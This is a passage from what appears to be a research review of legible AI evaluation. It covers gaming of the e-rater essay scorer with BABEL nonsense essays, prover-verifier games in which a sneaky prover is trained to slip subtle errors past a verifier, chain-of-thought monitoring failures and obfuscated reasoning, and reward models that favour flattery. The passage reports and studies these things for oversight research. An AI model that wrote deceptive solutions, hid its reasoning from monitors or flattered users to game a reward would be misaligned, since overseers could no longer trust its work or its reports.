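| Essay length | .57 / .66 | .74 / .81 | .81 / .84 | .87 / .87 | .73 / .76 |

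Replacing 60 obscure features with 12 readable ones did not lower the correlation with human ratings. Committee 1's weights correlated with those ratings about as well as the statistical weights did, but the share of essays given exactly the human score was 3 to 7 percentage points lower. With committee 2's weights, the correlation was 0.08 lower on one essay and 0.04 lower on the other, and exact agreement was 6 to 14 points lower. Scaling may explain some of committee 2's lower exact agreement, since its version also gave lower scores on average.

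This loss comes from experts refusing to reward what the raters appeared to reward, as an auditor might refuse to reward longer answers. It isn't strictly a legibility tax, because the statistical weights for the 12 features were just as readable as the committees' weights.

Committee 1 gave length a weight of 19% instead of 30%, yet its scores followed length more closely than those of any other method. This happened because the committee gave more weight than the regression had to the organisation and development features, which were the number of discourse units in the essay and the average number of words in each. Multiplying those two numbers gives roughly the essay's word count, so the extra weight restored the influence of length. The 19% figure described the formula correctly but understated how much length affected the scores. To notice this, a reader would have needed to know how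 the features overlap or to test the formula on real essays.

Experts might accept lower agreement with raters if their weights measured writing ability better, but the NAEP comparison gives no sign that they do. Committee 2's scores were slightly worse than the statistical version's at predicting how students did on other essays. But NAEP raters also graded those essays, so the comparison favours weights that reproduce those raters' habits.

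A more damaging result came from the essays where the score from a committee's weights differed most from the human rater's, by two to four points. Members saw both scores without knowing which was which, and either chose one or gave their own. On the informative essay, committee 2's new scores correlated 0.80 with the human ratings and only 0.28 with the scores from its own weights. Members mainly cited content and organisation, and some of the overrated essays merely restated the question. Changing the weights cannot correct this if no feature measures whether an essay answers the question.

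Ben-Simon and Bennett also question the human ratings, suggesting that raters under pressure to work fast and agree with each other may concentrate on grammar and spelling, where errors are quick to spot. If so, the criteria NAEP applied in practice were its raters' habits, which its published rubric only partly described and the regression recovered. Stable habits would also explain why the statistical weights carried over to new topics. On two further informative essay topics, scores using the statistical weights had correlations of 0.75 and 0.67 with human ratings, compared with 0.58 and 0.50 for scores using committee 2's weights.

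Ben-Simon and Bennett recommend that experts start from the statistical weights and adjust them only somewhat. Committee 1 did roughly that, and its scores correlated at 0.90 and 0.92 with those from the statistical version. Agreement fell only slightly, partly because the committee made only small changes. The recommendation is also based on two committees, one program and one school grade.

### Nonsense essays and the test-makers' reply

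Les Perelman, a former director of writing programmes at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is an outside critic of e-rater. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) describes a program that he and three undergraduates wrote in 2014. It turns one to three keywords into an essay of fluent nonsense, and they based its design largely on the features that Attali and Burstein had published. Perelman submitted 38 of these essays to ETS's practice site for the GRE. One contains the claim that "theatre is the most fundamental analysis of human life" and later mentions pendulums and gamma rays. Sixteen of the 38 got the top score of 6, and 14 of those were between 950 and 999 words long.

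Each feature looks sensible on its own. Good writers tend to know more words and to write more in half an hour, so rare words and length predict human ratings as long as people write normally. But someone who knows which features are counted can use rare words and write at length without writing well. Rudin responded to worries about gaming by arguing that a well-designed score should be hard to raise without real improvement, and e-rater failed that test. Publishing the features made the program easier to game, but it also helped a critic see where to look for flaws.

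Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, largely confirmed the problem from ETS's side. They generated 106,239 BABEL essays on real exam questions, and the 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5 and flagged none. They reply that a person also reads the essay on high-stakes tests. Under the GRE procedure that Perelman quotes, ETS averages the human and e-rater scores if they are close. If they are not, a second person scores the essay and ETS discards e-rater's score.

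ETS already had filters for off-topic and repetitive essays, and Cahill and colleagues added one for BABEL. The scoring formula doesn't account for whether a feature's value is plausible, so it gives more credit to words rarer than any student would use. A classifier trained on the same features can learn to recognize values that don't occur in real essays. Theirs separated BABEL essays from genuine ones without error on 41,260 test essays. Among 434,656 real exam essays, it flagged fewer than 100, nearly all of which human raters had given a 1 or found unscorable.

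Perelman objects that nobody could use BABEL in an exam room, so the filter solves a problem that doesn't exist. The real risk is students who pad their essays and memorise long words. Cahill and colleagues cite an experiment in which replacing up to 5% of an essay's words with longer, rarer synonyms left 80 to 90% of scores unchanged. This is somewhat reassuring about vocabulary, but 5% of a 200-word essay is only ten words, and the experiment did not test padding. Coaching may also raise scores. Perelman cites ETS research in which e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher, on average, than human raters did. The researchers thought memorised passages might be one reason.

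### TOEFL and language-model scorers in 2025 and 2026

ETS relied mainly on human readers to catch nonsense responses, and on the TOEFL that protection seems to be shrinking. In the version introduced in January 2026, an AI engine scores the writing and speaking answers, while human ratings train the engine and provide oversight, according to ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT® Enhancements* (2026). TOEFL Resources, an independent website, quotes an ETS document saying that people review "a sample of the machine-scored responses", whereas previously every response had a human score. Manna (2025), in *TOEFL iBT® Technical Manual*, mentions both AI and human scoring, but Ren (2026), in *Comparing New TOEFL 2026 with Former TOEFL 2023 and IELTS*, finds it unclear from the documentation whether every response gets both.

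ETS discloses what kinds of features the engine uses, and Manna lists examples under each part of the writing rubric. For content, where the rubric asks for relevant and well-elaborated explanations, the examples are the number of sentences, discourse coherence and similarity to the question. The engine learns to map such features to human scores. In explaining how, Manna gives no weights or agreement figures and doesn't say whether a neural network does the mapping. ETS tells teachers that the engine follows the criteria in the scoring guides, but the engine does so only as far as the human raters followed them and the features can capture them.

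Ren credits ETS with publishing what the engine measures, but argues that a longer, loosely related answer could score higher on the content features. The email task tells candidates to write as much as they can. Ren infers this risk from the feature list, without test essays to support it, and the report appears on the website of IELTS, a competing test. The worry is still plausible, because committee 1's scores followed length through features with other names. ETS says the role of some features needs rethinking, mainly for unsupervised writing, because AI can now improve those aspects of writing with little effort.

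Unlike the early e-rater, a general-purpose language model can respond to what an essay means, but it has no table of scoring weights for a committee to dispute. It also doesn't reliably match human raters, whether it applies one overall rubric or separate criteria. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025) compared five models with human raters on university essays and found kappas between −0.04 and 0.02, no better than chance. Kappa can be low when most essays deserve similar scores, so the models may have done better than these values suggest. But the models agreed moderately with one another on coherence, originality and the overall score. They may have shared criteria that the raters did not, and nobody can look up those criteria as the committees looked up the 30% weight e-rater gave to length.

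## Prover-verifier games: training solutions to be easy to check

A language model that scores essays can write out reasons for each score. Those reasons only help an auditor who can find the mistakes in them, and developers can train a model to make its mistakes easier to find. One method is a prover-verifier game, in which a prover model writes solutions and a weaker verifier model learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Most of the evidence comes from school mathematics, where a final answer is either right or wrong. The term "legibility tax" also comes from research on these games.

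### The original game

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a game for yes-or-no questions. The verifier earns reward for answering correctly, and the prover earns reward whenever the verifier answers "yes", even when the correct answer is "no". They therefore cooperate when the correct answer is "yes" and compete when it is "no", so the verifier does best by accepting only claims it can check. Success is defined by two standards from the theory of interactive proofs. A verifier is complete if some prover can always convince it of a true "yes", and sound if no prover can convince it of a false one.

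In one test, the verifier had to decide whether a small grid of red and blue squares contained a plus sign of a particular colour. It could examine only part of the grid, so it relied on the prover to send coordinates. When there was no such plus sign, the prover sent the coordinates of the patch that looked most like one, and the verifier learned to reject it. Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and kept training the prover to fool it. The verifier still accepted every true claim and almost no false ones. Another verifier, trained only with a cooperative prover, accepted every false claim, which suggests that a checker trained only on helpful explanations may learn to accept any explanation.

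The order in which the players choose their strategies also matters. If the prover commits first, the verifier can exploit anything the prover's messages reveal about the truth, so the prover does best by revealing nothing. If the verifier knows the question before it chooses its strategy, it can fix its answer to that question and ignore the prover. Of the eight arrangements analyzed, only two reliably lead to a complete and sound verifier, and in both the verifier commits first.

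### A small verifier and a prover with two roles

In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI extended the game to written solutions of grade-school word problems. They wanted solutions that people could check, but human checking is slow and expensive, so they used a small language model instead. The prover and verifier both came from the GPT-4 family. In the main experiment, the verifier's initial training (pretraining) used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's.

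One large model plays the prover in two roles, depending on its instructions. In the helpful role it has to explain a correct solution in detail. In the sneaky role it has to introduce a subtle flaw that changes the answer. Each round of training then has three steps:

1. The researchers train a fresh copy of the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using the same Bradley-Terry formula that developers use for reward models.
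2. They train a fresh copy of the prover on a separate set of problems. The helpful role earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that it scores highly.
3. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training data for the next round, so that a trick that worked once is less likely to work again.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) shows how the sneaky solutions change over rounds of training. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. After one round, the sneaky solution had the right steps but gave 5 × 9 as 36. After three rounds, it calculated Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. The later solution's arithmetic is correct, so a reader who checked only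 that would miss the error.

### The two reward functions

In the theoretical version of the game, the verifier gives each solution a score between 0 and 1. Its reward is

$$R_{\text{verifier}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{loss on helpful solutions}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{loss on sneaky solutions})$$

where the loss is zero if the verifier scores every correct solution 1 and every incorrect one 0.

The prover's reward has to meet two conditions. Any solution that fits the assigned role must earn more than any solution that does not, and among solutions that fit, a higher verifier score must earn more. The reward that worked best in practice was slightly different:

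$$R_{\text{prover}} = \begin{cases} s\,(v - \bar{v}) & \text{if } v > \bar{v} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $v$ is the verifier's score for a solution, $\bar{v}$ is the average score across a batch of solutions to the same problem, and $s$ is +1 if the solution fits the role and −1 otherwise.

Suppose the verifier gives four of the helpful prover's solutions scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, which average 0.5. If the first is correct, it earns 1.5, and if the second is incorrect, it earns −0.5. The last two earn −1 even if they are correct. A correct but unconvincing solution can therefore earn less than an incorrect but mildly convincing one. This breaks the first condition of the theory, and Kirchner and colleagues did it deliberately to prioritize convincingness over correctness. This choice may also be one source of the legibility tax, since it discourages correct solutions that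 a small model cannot follow.

The researchers also tried a reward that followed the theory, but it worked less well. It gave a solution the verifier's score if the solution fit the prover's role, and −2 if it did not. The helpful and sneaky solutions drifted into different styles, and a tiny model could tell them apart throughout training. The researchers suspect that the verifier then learned to recognise the styles instead of learning to find errors.

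### What Theorem 1 guarantees

For written solutions, completeness means that the helpful prover solves every problem correctly and the verifier accepts all of those solutions. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same model family could write. By Theorem 1, both properties hold exactly when the players are at a Stackelberg equilibrium, where the verifier first chooses how to check, anticipating that the provers will respond with whatever earns them the most.

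The proof assumes that a prover could be any function from problems to solutions. Real language models can represent only some of these functions, and their output is partly random. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium, and Kirchner and colleagues aim only for approximate versions of the two properties.

The theorem also doesn't ensure that a solution contains any reasoning, because "correct" here means only that the final answer is right. A verifier that could solve every problem by itself would be complete and sound even if the prover wrote only "45". The prover has to show its work only because the verifier is too weak to judge the answer without it. The researchers had to test separately whether people can follow that work.

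### The test on human readers

The main test used 75 contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution and no calculator or scratch paper. Kirchner and colleagues balanced correct and incorrect solutions and left out problems that the model always got right or always got wrong. They also excluded four contractors who did no better than chance, which left nearly 16,000 judgments.

Training for correctness alone made the prover much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. The contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately, making nearly twice as many errors as on less optimised solutions, according to OpenAI. The decline was steepest on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where a reader's check is most valuable.

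The game, which the researchers call checkability training, avoided this. The helpful prover became more accurate over the rounds, and the contractors became better and faster at judging its solutions. By the end, they judged these solutions as well as they had judged the starting model's, which resembled the human-written mathematics in its training data. But the prover's accuracy rose only half as much as it had under training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee put the final accuracy at 60% with checkability training and 80% with training for correctness alone, a legibility tax of 20 percentage points when the target is the right final answer. If the rise was exactly half as large, the starting model must have been right about 40% of the time.

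This figure compares two training procedures, not the best legible prover with the best prover of any kind. Stopping the correctness training earlier, while the solutions were still readable, might have lost less accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues mention this possibility but know of no principled rule for when to stop.

### Verifier size and deliberate deception

The verifier's size mattered most at the extremes. Training went similarly with verifiers that had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak, rambling solutions. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were often correct but hard to read, and the verifier did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, though they can't rule out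 poor tuning. Another possible reason is that a verifier of equal ability needs fewer written steps. Either way, a developer who wants legible solutions has to choose a verifier that can follow them but needs the steps explained.

The verifier's size also affected its resistance to attack. The researchers trained new sneaky provers with three rewards, one of which was simply the verifier's score, as in ordinary training against a reward model. After the first round, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute. Against verifiers with a thousandth, two of the three kept working until round 4.

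The evidence on whether people can spot deliberately misleading solutions is much weaker. It comes from an earlier pilot in which ten contractors had a minute per solution. They judged sneaky solutions from later rounds less accurately, which suggests that the flaws had become subtler. But they saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice would have hidden some of any real decline, and fatigue could have produced a false one. The larger experiment shows only that people got better at catching accidental mistakes, because its incorrect solutions came from provers that were not instructed to deceive.

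### A separate model to write the explanation

In the original experiment, the prover worked out its answer in the same text that the reader had to check. Kirchner and colleagues thought this might have exaggerated the tax, and proposed letting one model solve the problem in any way and training a second to turn the result into a readable solution. Kim and Lee built a version of this in 2026. They trained a solver for correctness and froze it. They then trained a translator to rewrite the solver's output, a sneaky translator to write convincing solutions with wrong answers, and a small verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

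They also changed the definition of completeness to require only that the verifier accept correct solutions. A model can then count as checkable even if it gets some problems wrong, which is more realistic than requiring it to be right every time.

On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, so translation lost almost no accuracy. Kim and Lee's version of the older method reached only 22.3%. That comparison is less informative than it looks because they used different models and a different training algorithm from the original, gave the sneaky prover the correct answer, and stopped after four rounds when the sneaky prover could no longer catch up. They also acknowledge that the older method gives the prover no room to reason before it writes the solution. Adding that room might have recovered some of the lost accuracy without a translator.

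The models were small and fairly weak. The solver and translators started from Llama-2-7b-chat, which solved only 9.6% of the problems before training, and the verifier had 1.5 billion parameters. Kim and Lee did not test the solutions on people, so the legibility tax may have disappeared because the translator kept the answers without making the solutions much easier to check. They observe that the translations generally became shorter and more structured, but this is weaker evidence of legibility than a 45-second test with people.

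#### What "faithful" means for a translator

Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, and the translator reached 99.8% on this measure. Earlier sections used "faithful" for stated criteria that actually produce the verdict, which is a much stronger requirement. The translator is instructed to keep the solver's reasoning, but the reward depends only on the answer. A translator could therefore replace the solver's whole argument with a different one that has the same final answer and still count as faithful.

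One of the published samples is about a library that lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, for a total of 42 + 126 = 168. The solver's text and the untrained translator's both include this addition. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translation lists 42 books for yesterday and 126 for today, then gives the answer as 168 without adding them. The sneaky translation from the same round lists the same two numbers but gives the answer as 126. The two texts contain essentially the same reasoning, so a reader can tell which is right only by going back to the question and doing the addition that training had removed.

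A different problem arises when the solver is wrong. A faithful translator then has to write up the wrong answer, and Kim and Lee note in their proof that it is trying to trick the verifier, as the sneaky translator does. Their practical reward is meant to discourage this by turning a high verifier score into a penalty whenever the solver is wrong. But a below-average score gets a flat 2-point penalty, while the penalty for an above-average score cannot exceed about 1.7 because training compares only four translations at a time. An above-average defence of a wrong answer is therefore still penalised less than a below-average one.

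### How readable reasoning models already are

Most recent language models write a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers train this text mainly to lead to correct answers, as Kirchner and colleagues did in their correctness-only experiment, so it might have become just as unreadable as the solutions in that experiment. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found little sign of this. They had a language model grade five models' reasoning on difficult benchmarks for legibility (whether a person could follow it) and coverage (whether it contained every step needed to reach the answer). Legibility scores ranged from 97% to almost 100%, and coverage from 95% to 99%.

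These scores are easier to get than a good result in the 45-second test, because the grader has no time limit and doesn't have to find errors. One example in its instructions gives a correct proof, then adds an invented "Newton's law of triangles", and still gets full marks because a reader could follow both parts. Emmons and colleagues also graded only reasoning that had led to a correct answer, so their scores largely leave out the problems on which OpenAI's contractors struggled most. They checked the grader by scrambling text and deleting steps, and its scores fell as expected, but they did not compare it with human readers on a large scale.

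In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) showed 100 people answers to questions about overlapping events, such as where someone worked during a given period. Each participant saw one of four kinds of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning averaged 3.39 out of 5 for interpretability, the lowest of the four. Summaries of it averaged about 4.5, and short, correct steps written by a program averaged about 4.8. On the DeepMind scale, DeepSeek-R1 had scored 99.2% for legibility. The tasks were different, and the participants rated how clear the reasoning seemed without having to find errors in it. Still, a language model is evidently a poor guide to how tiring a text is for people.

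The same study suggests that training on readable reasoning can make a model's answers less accurate. Bhambri and colleagues trained four small models on each kind of reasoning, and in three of them DeepSeek-R1's text produced the most accurate answers. The clear, correct steps produced the least accurate ones. In a separate experiment, they trained two smaller models on deliberately wrong steps followed by right answers. On the questions about overlapping events, one model was right 64% of the time after training on wrong steps and 53% after training on correct ones. The other was right 46% and 40% of the time. On a second set of questions, training on correct steps gave better results by 5 or 6 points, so wrong steps are not generally an advantage. But a model can evidently learn to give right answers after wrong reasoning, so a right answer is weak evidence that the written steps produced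 it.

### Legible to a model or to a person

Checkability training relies on small models being a reasonable substitute for people. That worked for short solutions to school problems, but it may not work for long chains of thought. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models. They cut each one off at many points, gave the part before each cut to a much weaker model and recorded whether it could finish the problem. Reasoning scored highly if it helped the weaker model from early on.

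The most accurate model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, came 11th of the 12 on this measure. Accuracy and helpfulness correlated at −0.39 overall, with large exceptions. Kimi-K2-Thinking was third for accuracy and first for helpfulness, and DeepSeek-R1, which was about as accurate, was third for helpfulness. Both write at great length, and longer reasoning tended to help the weaker models. The people in the earlier study found DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning the most demanding to read. Neither study tested people and models on the same texts, but a developer who trains for checkability by small models could end up with reasoning that those models can check easily but people find demanding to read.

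In mathematics, reasoning that helped weaker models was also easier for them to check and led to fewer false alarms about planted errors. On graduate-level science questions, this relationship disappeared once Roytburg and colleagues controlled for length. They suggest that the weak models lacked the facts needed to check the claims, however clear the reasoning was. A layperson would have the same problem checking an evaluator's justification for a medical or legal judgment.

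They also tested three reward models, including one that scores individual steps. Among correct solutions, the scores were almost unrelated to how much the reasoning helped a weaker model. Training against these reward models would therefore do little to make reasoning more legible in this sense.

### Keeping written reasoning informative

Rewarding reasoning for being readable can change what it reveals. Emmons and colleagues advise against training on their own scores, because a model might learn to satisfy the grader without becoming any easier to monitor. Kirchner and colleagues had a similar worry about their method, that pressure on the chain of thought might encourage a model to hide its intentions. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways in which training only the final output can also go wrong. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs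 may start to produce safe-looking reasoning too, and safe-looking reasoning may get reinforced because it makes safe-looking outputs more likely.

A frozen solver with a separate translator avoids this problem, because training the translator cannot change how the solver reasons. This setup requires a second model, and readers who see only the translation cannot see the original reasoning directly. Users of commercial models are already in a similar position. Roytburg and colleagues had to leave out GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models because their providers release only summaries of their reasoning.

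Legible reasoning can also leave out what influenced the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports monitoring failures even on tasks hard enough that a model has to write down the reasoning it needs, where a monitor might be expected to see it, though only for harmless behaviours that stood in for dangerous ones. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies badly specified rewards as another possible cause of such failures. An evaluator trained on flawed ratings might therefore be especially likely to give reasons that omit the flaw it has learned.

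### When an evaluator has to justify a verdict

Prover-verifier games make solutions legible, but not the criteria used to score them. The verifier in the OpenAI experiment is itself an evaluator, and its criteria are as hard to read as a reward model's. Training made the prover's mathematics easier for people to check, but it did not show them why the verifier had scored one solution above another.

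A developer could still train an evaluator as the prover. The evaluator would write a score and a justification for each essay, a weaker model would judge whether the score was right, and a sneaky version of the evaluator would argue for wrong scores. Every training essay would need a trusted label. Kirchner and colleagues say their method works with any finite set of labels and name human preference data as a possible next step. But an essay's label is a rater's opinion, unlike the answer to a sum, which is the same whoever marks it. If raters favour long essays, the game would reward justifications for high scores on long essays and treat arguments against the raters' scores as deceptive.

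Even a perfect justification covers only one case. Suppose a lender's evaluator refuses an applicant and correctly cites two missed payments. The applicant can check that statement in seconds, but it doesn't show whether the evaluator approved other people with two missed payments, or whether the refusal also depended on the applicant's postcode. To find out, auditors need either verdicts on many applicants to compare or a readable version of the criteria, such as a rubric rewritten from an opaque reward model.

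Translation is also riskier for verdicts than for mathematics. A valid proof establishes its conclusion however the author found it. Kirchner and colleagues rely on this when they distinguish legibility, which lets a reader check an answer, from explainability, which describes how the model reached it. Someone refused a loan usually wants both. A translator that only has to match the verdict could justify a refusal with respectable reasons that played no part in the decision and still score 99.8% on Kim and Lee's measure of faithfulness.

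The adversarial part of the method is easier to transfer. A bank that wants to know whether its staff can check an evaluator's justifications could test them by mixing in persuasive justifications for wrong verdicts and setting a realistic time limit. Anil and colleagues' cooperatively trained verifier failed, which suggests that practicing only on sound justifications would prepare staff poorly.

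Checking could also continue after training. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that developers have mainly used prover-verifier games as a training device, and contrasts them with systems that check each answer when a model gives it. Good average results in training don't guarantee that the justification a particular loan officer reads is sound. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2025) studies weak verifiers that learn to interact with a strong prover. The most useful exchange for an evaluator might be a test of faithfulness, in which the evaluator resubmits the application with one detail changed, such as the postcode, and sees whether the verdict changes too.

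## Turning an opaque reward model into readable criteria

Sodhi and colleagues built a program called ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization) to describe what a reward model rewards in general, instead of justifying one verdict at a time. It searches for a rubric that makes a language-model judge agree with the reward model as closely as possible. People who write a rubric by hand usually check it against a small set of human preferences, while a reward model may learn from millions. A rubric extracted from the reward model could be as readable as a handwritten one and reflect that larger body of data.

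### How ARGO searches for a rubric

For each pair of answers, the reward model gives a probability $p$ that the first one is better. The judge, a reasoning model that follows the candidate rubric, gives its own probability $q$. ARGO looks for the rubric with the lowest average value of

$$p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

This quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two probabilities match and grows as they move apart. If the reward model gives the first answer a 90% chance and the judge gives it 40%, the penalty is about 0.55. If the figures are 55% and 45%, they still pick different winners, but the penalty is only 0.02. The search therefore gives the most weight to pairs on which the reward model is confident. The accuracy figures that Sodhi and colleagues report are cruder because they count each of these disagreements as one miss.

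Another language model writes the rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it to write better ones. Each round has four steps:

1. The writer produces candidate rubrics, each with its own criteria, descriptions and scoring scheme.
2. The judge applies every candidate to a set of training pairs, and a candidate's score is its average agreement with the reward model.
3. A training update makes the writer more likely to produce rubrics like the high-scoring ones.
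4. The program reviews the latest attempts and rewrites the writer's prompt to include what worked and what didn't.

The reward model and the judge stay the same throughout. No step measures whether a person can follow the rubric, so ARGO would keep a confusing sentence if it helped the judge.

### What the rubrics revealed

Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models for chat. One learned from the preferences of population A, who resembled ordinary ChatGPT users, and the other from those of population B, experts who knew more about OpenAI's policies.

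One of the best rubrics for population A tolerates minor inaccuracies and puts relevance and concrete output ahead of accuracy. According to a list of biases, the reward model also seems to favour answers that accept the user's premise and confirm the user's guess in a confident tone, and it may penalise answers that decline to speculate. Sodhi and colleagues warn that training a chatbot on these scores could produce confident answers whose errors only show up on closer reading. They compare the bias towards agreement to the flattery that OpenAI reported in GPT-4o.

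The rubrics for population B reward responses that do exactly what the user requested, with few extras. They penalise invented details and false claims of having done something, such as sending an email, and they favour refusals under 60 words.

Sodhi and colleagues say that the rubrics reflect differences between experts and ordinary users, and also between the prompts and answers each group saw. The contrast between the rubrics therefore doesn't by itself show that experts care more about accuracy. Running both reward models on one shared set of answer pairs would show how much of the contrast comes from the people.

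ARGO also produced rubrics for a reward model that scores web pages. These gave the most weight to content, layout and typography, and less to whether the page worked. In one example, the reward model gave the better-looking of two pages a higher score even though its buttons were broken. The model was trained on human comparisons of how pages looked, so its scores roughly reflected its training. Using its score as the only measure of a good page would be a mistake, and Sodhi and colleagues suggest adding a separate signal for functionality.

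The example is useful because the reward model itself makes the choice that the rubric predicts. A more systematic test of faithfulness would use many pairs of answers that differ in only one respect, such as whether they accept a false premise, and check whether the reward model's scores differ as the rubric implies. Sodhi and colleagues don't report such a test.

### What 76% agreement leaves out

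For population A, the rubrics were about 76% accurate when ARGO trained them on the reward model's labels, and about 64% accurate when it trained them on the users' original labels. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model smooths out noise in individual choices, which gives the search a cleaner target.

The 76% appears to be agreement with the reward model on new pairs, which is the main text's definition of accuracy. It is unclear from the appendix that gives both figures whether the 64% also measures agreement with the reward model. If it does, the gap is unsurprising, because rubrics trained to match the reward model should match it better than rubrics trained to match something else. If the 64% is agreement with users, noise alone could explain the gap. A rubric that matches the reward model on 76% of pairs would match users on only 64% if users' choices differed at random from the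 reward model's in about 23% of pairs.

Neither figure measures the legibility tax against human preferences. That would require knowing how often the reward model and the rubric each match people's choices. For instance, if the reward model matched people's choices on 75% of pairs, a rubric that agreed with the reward model on 76% of pairs could match people on anything from 51%, if the reward model was right in every disagreement, to 99%, if it was wrong in every one.

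For an audit of the reward model itself, the 24% of pairs on which it disagreed with the judge using the rubric matter more. Some of these pairs may be near-ties, and on others the judge may have misapplied a sound criterion. The rest reflect behaviour that the rubric doesn't describe. Sodhi and colleagues don't say how large each group is. An auditor could start with the disagreements where the reward model was confident, since these are the most likely to reveal a missing criterion.

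The search could easily miss a rare habit of the reward model. If a flattering first sentence decided which answer the reward model preferred in 2% of pairs, describing that habit would raise the rubric's accuracy by at most two points. But a chatbot trained on the reward model's scores could learn to open every answer with flattery.

The 76% agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. A capable judge with no rubric would probably agree with the reward model on many pairs, because both tend to favour relevant, well-written answers. Sodhi and colleagues don't report how often such a judge would agree. A rubric can reproduce the reward model's verdicts without containing the criteria behind them, just as the translator in the prover-verifier games could keep an answer while replacing the reasoning.

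### Accuracy rose as the weights disappeared

The rubrics for population B went through three stages over 1,000 training steps. In the first 200 steps they relied on gates, rules that cap the score when an answer commits a particular fault. An invented citation, for example, limited the overall score to 3. From step 200 to step 599, the rubrics listed categories with percentage weights, such as 30% for fulfilling the task, 20% for accuracy and 5% for safety. After step 600 most of the gates and weights were gone, and the judge decided how to combine the criteria. Accuracy jumped at both transitions.

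Sodhi and colleagues explain that the gates were brittle and easy to misapply, and that simpler rubrics worked better on new pairs. This is plausible, but the later rubrics had also received more training, so better descriptions of the criteria may account for part of the gain. Restoring explicit weights to a late rubric and retesting it would help settle the question.

If dropping the weights did help, the improvement came with a small loss of legibility. With weights of 30% for fulfilling the task and 20% for accuracy, a reader can work out that two extra points for the first make up for three lost points for the second, and can object to that tradeoff. The late rubrics still name both qualities but don't state how much each one counts. They are shorter and easier to read, but an auditor can learn less from them about what happens when two good qualities conflict.

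The excerpts for population B contain such a conflict. One criterion requires answers to match the user's language, while a note on biases allows a mismatch if the answer is fluent and natural. Different judges might reconcile these instructions differently.

### Naming the features inside a model

Other researchers leave the scoring to numbers and try to name what the numbers measure. Most of them use a sparse autoencoder. A language model represents a passage as a list of thousands of numbers, few of which mean anything on their own. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite this list, $x$, as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary:

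$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

The vector $z$ records how strongly each feature is present, and the TopK step sets all but the $K$ largest values to zero. The matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ then rebuilds the original list $x$ as $\hat{x}$, and training makes $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to respond to one recognisable kind of text, such as refusals or bulleted lists. Training doesn't name the features, so a person or, more often now, a language model names each one by reading passages where it is strong and guessing what they have in common. An auditor who reads the name therefore depends on that guess as well as on the autoencoder.

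In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) apply the method to preference data. They convert both answers in a pair into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and train the autoencoder on the difference between them. The autoencoder has just 32 features for each dataset, about four of which are active in a typical pair. A feature's value is positive when the first answer has more of it and negative when the second does. They then use a simple regression to estimate how much each feature raises or lowers an answer's chance of being preferred, holding the difference in length constant.

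SARM, which Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, introduced, puts the autoencoder inside the reward model. They cut a Llama-3 language model in half, attach the autoencoder at the cut, and compute the reward as

$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of feature $i$. This is the same arithmetic as the lender's points formula, but with far more terms. The version based on an eight-billion-parameter model has about 65,000 features, and up to 192 can be active for one answer. Nobody could check that many terms in 45 seconds, even if every name were right.

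### How much accuracy the named features keep

Movva and colleagues compare how well their features and a reward model predict human labels on five datasets. They measure accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random pair in which the first answer won above a random pair in which it lost. Guessing gives 0.5. The last column shows the features' improvement over guessing as a share of the reward model's improvement.

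| Dataset | Reward model | Text embeddings | Sparse features | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena (public votes on chatbot answers) | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM (conversations about values) | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment (conversations about values) | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit (upvotes on comments) | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 | 65% |
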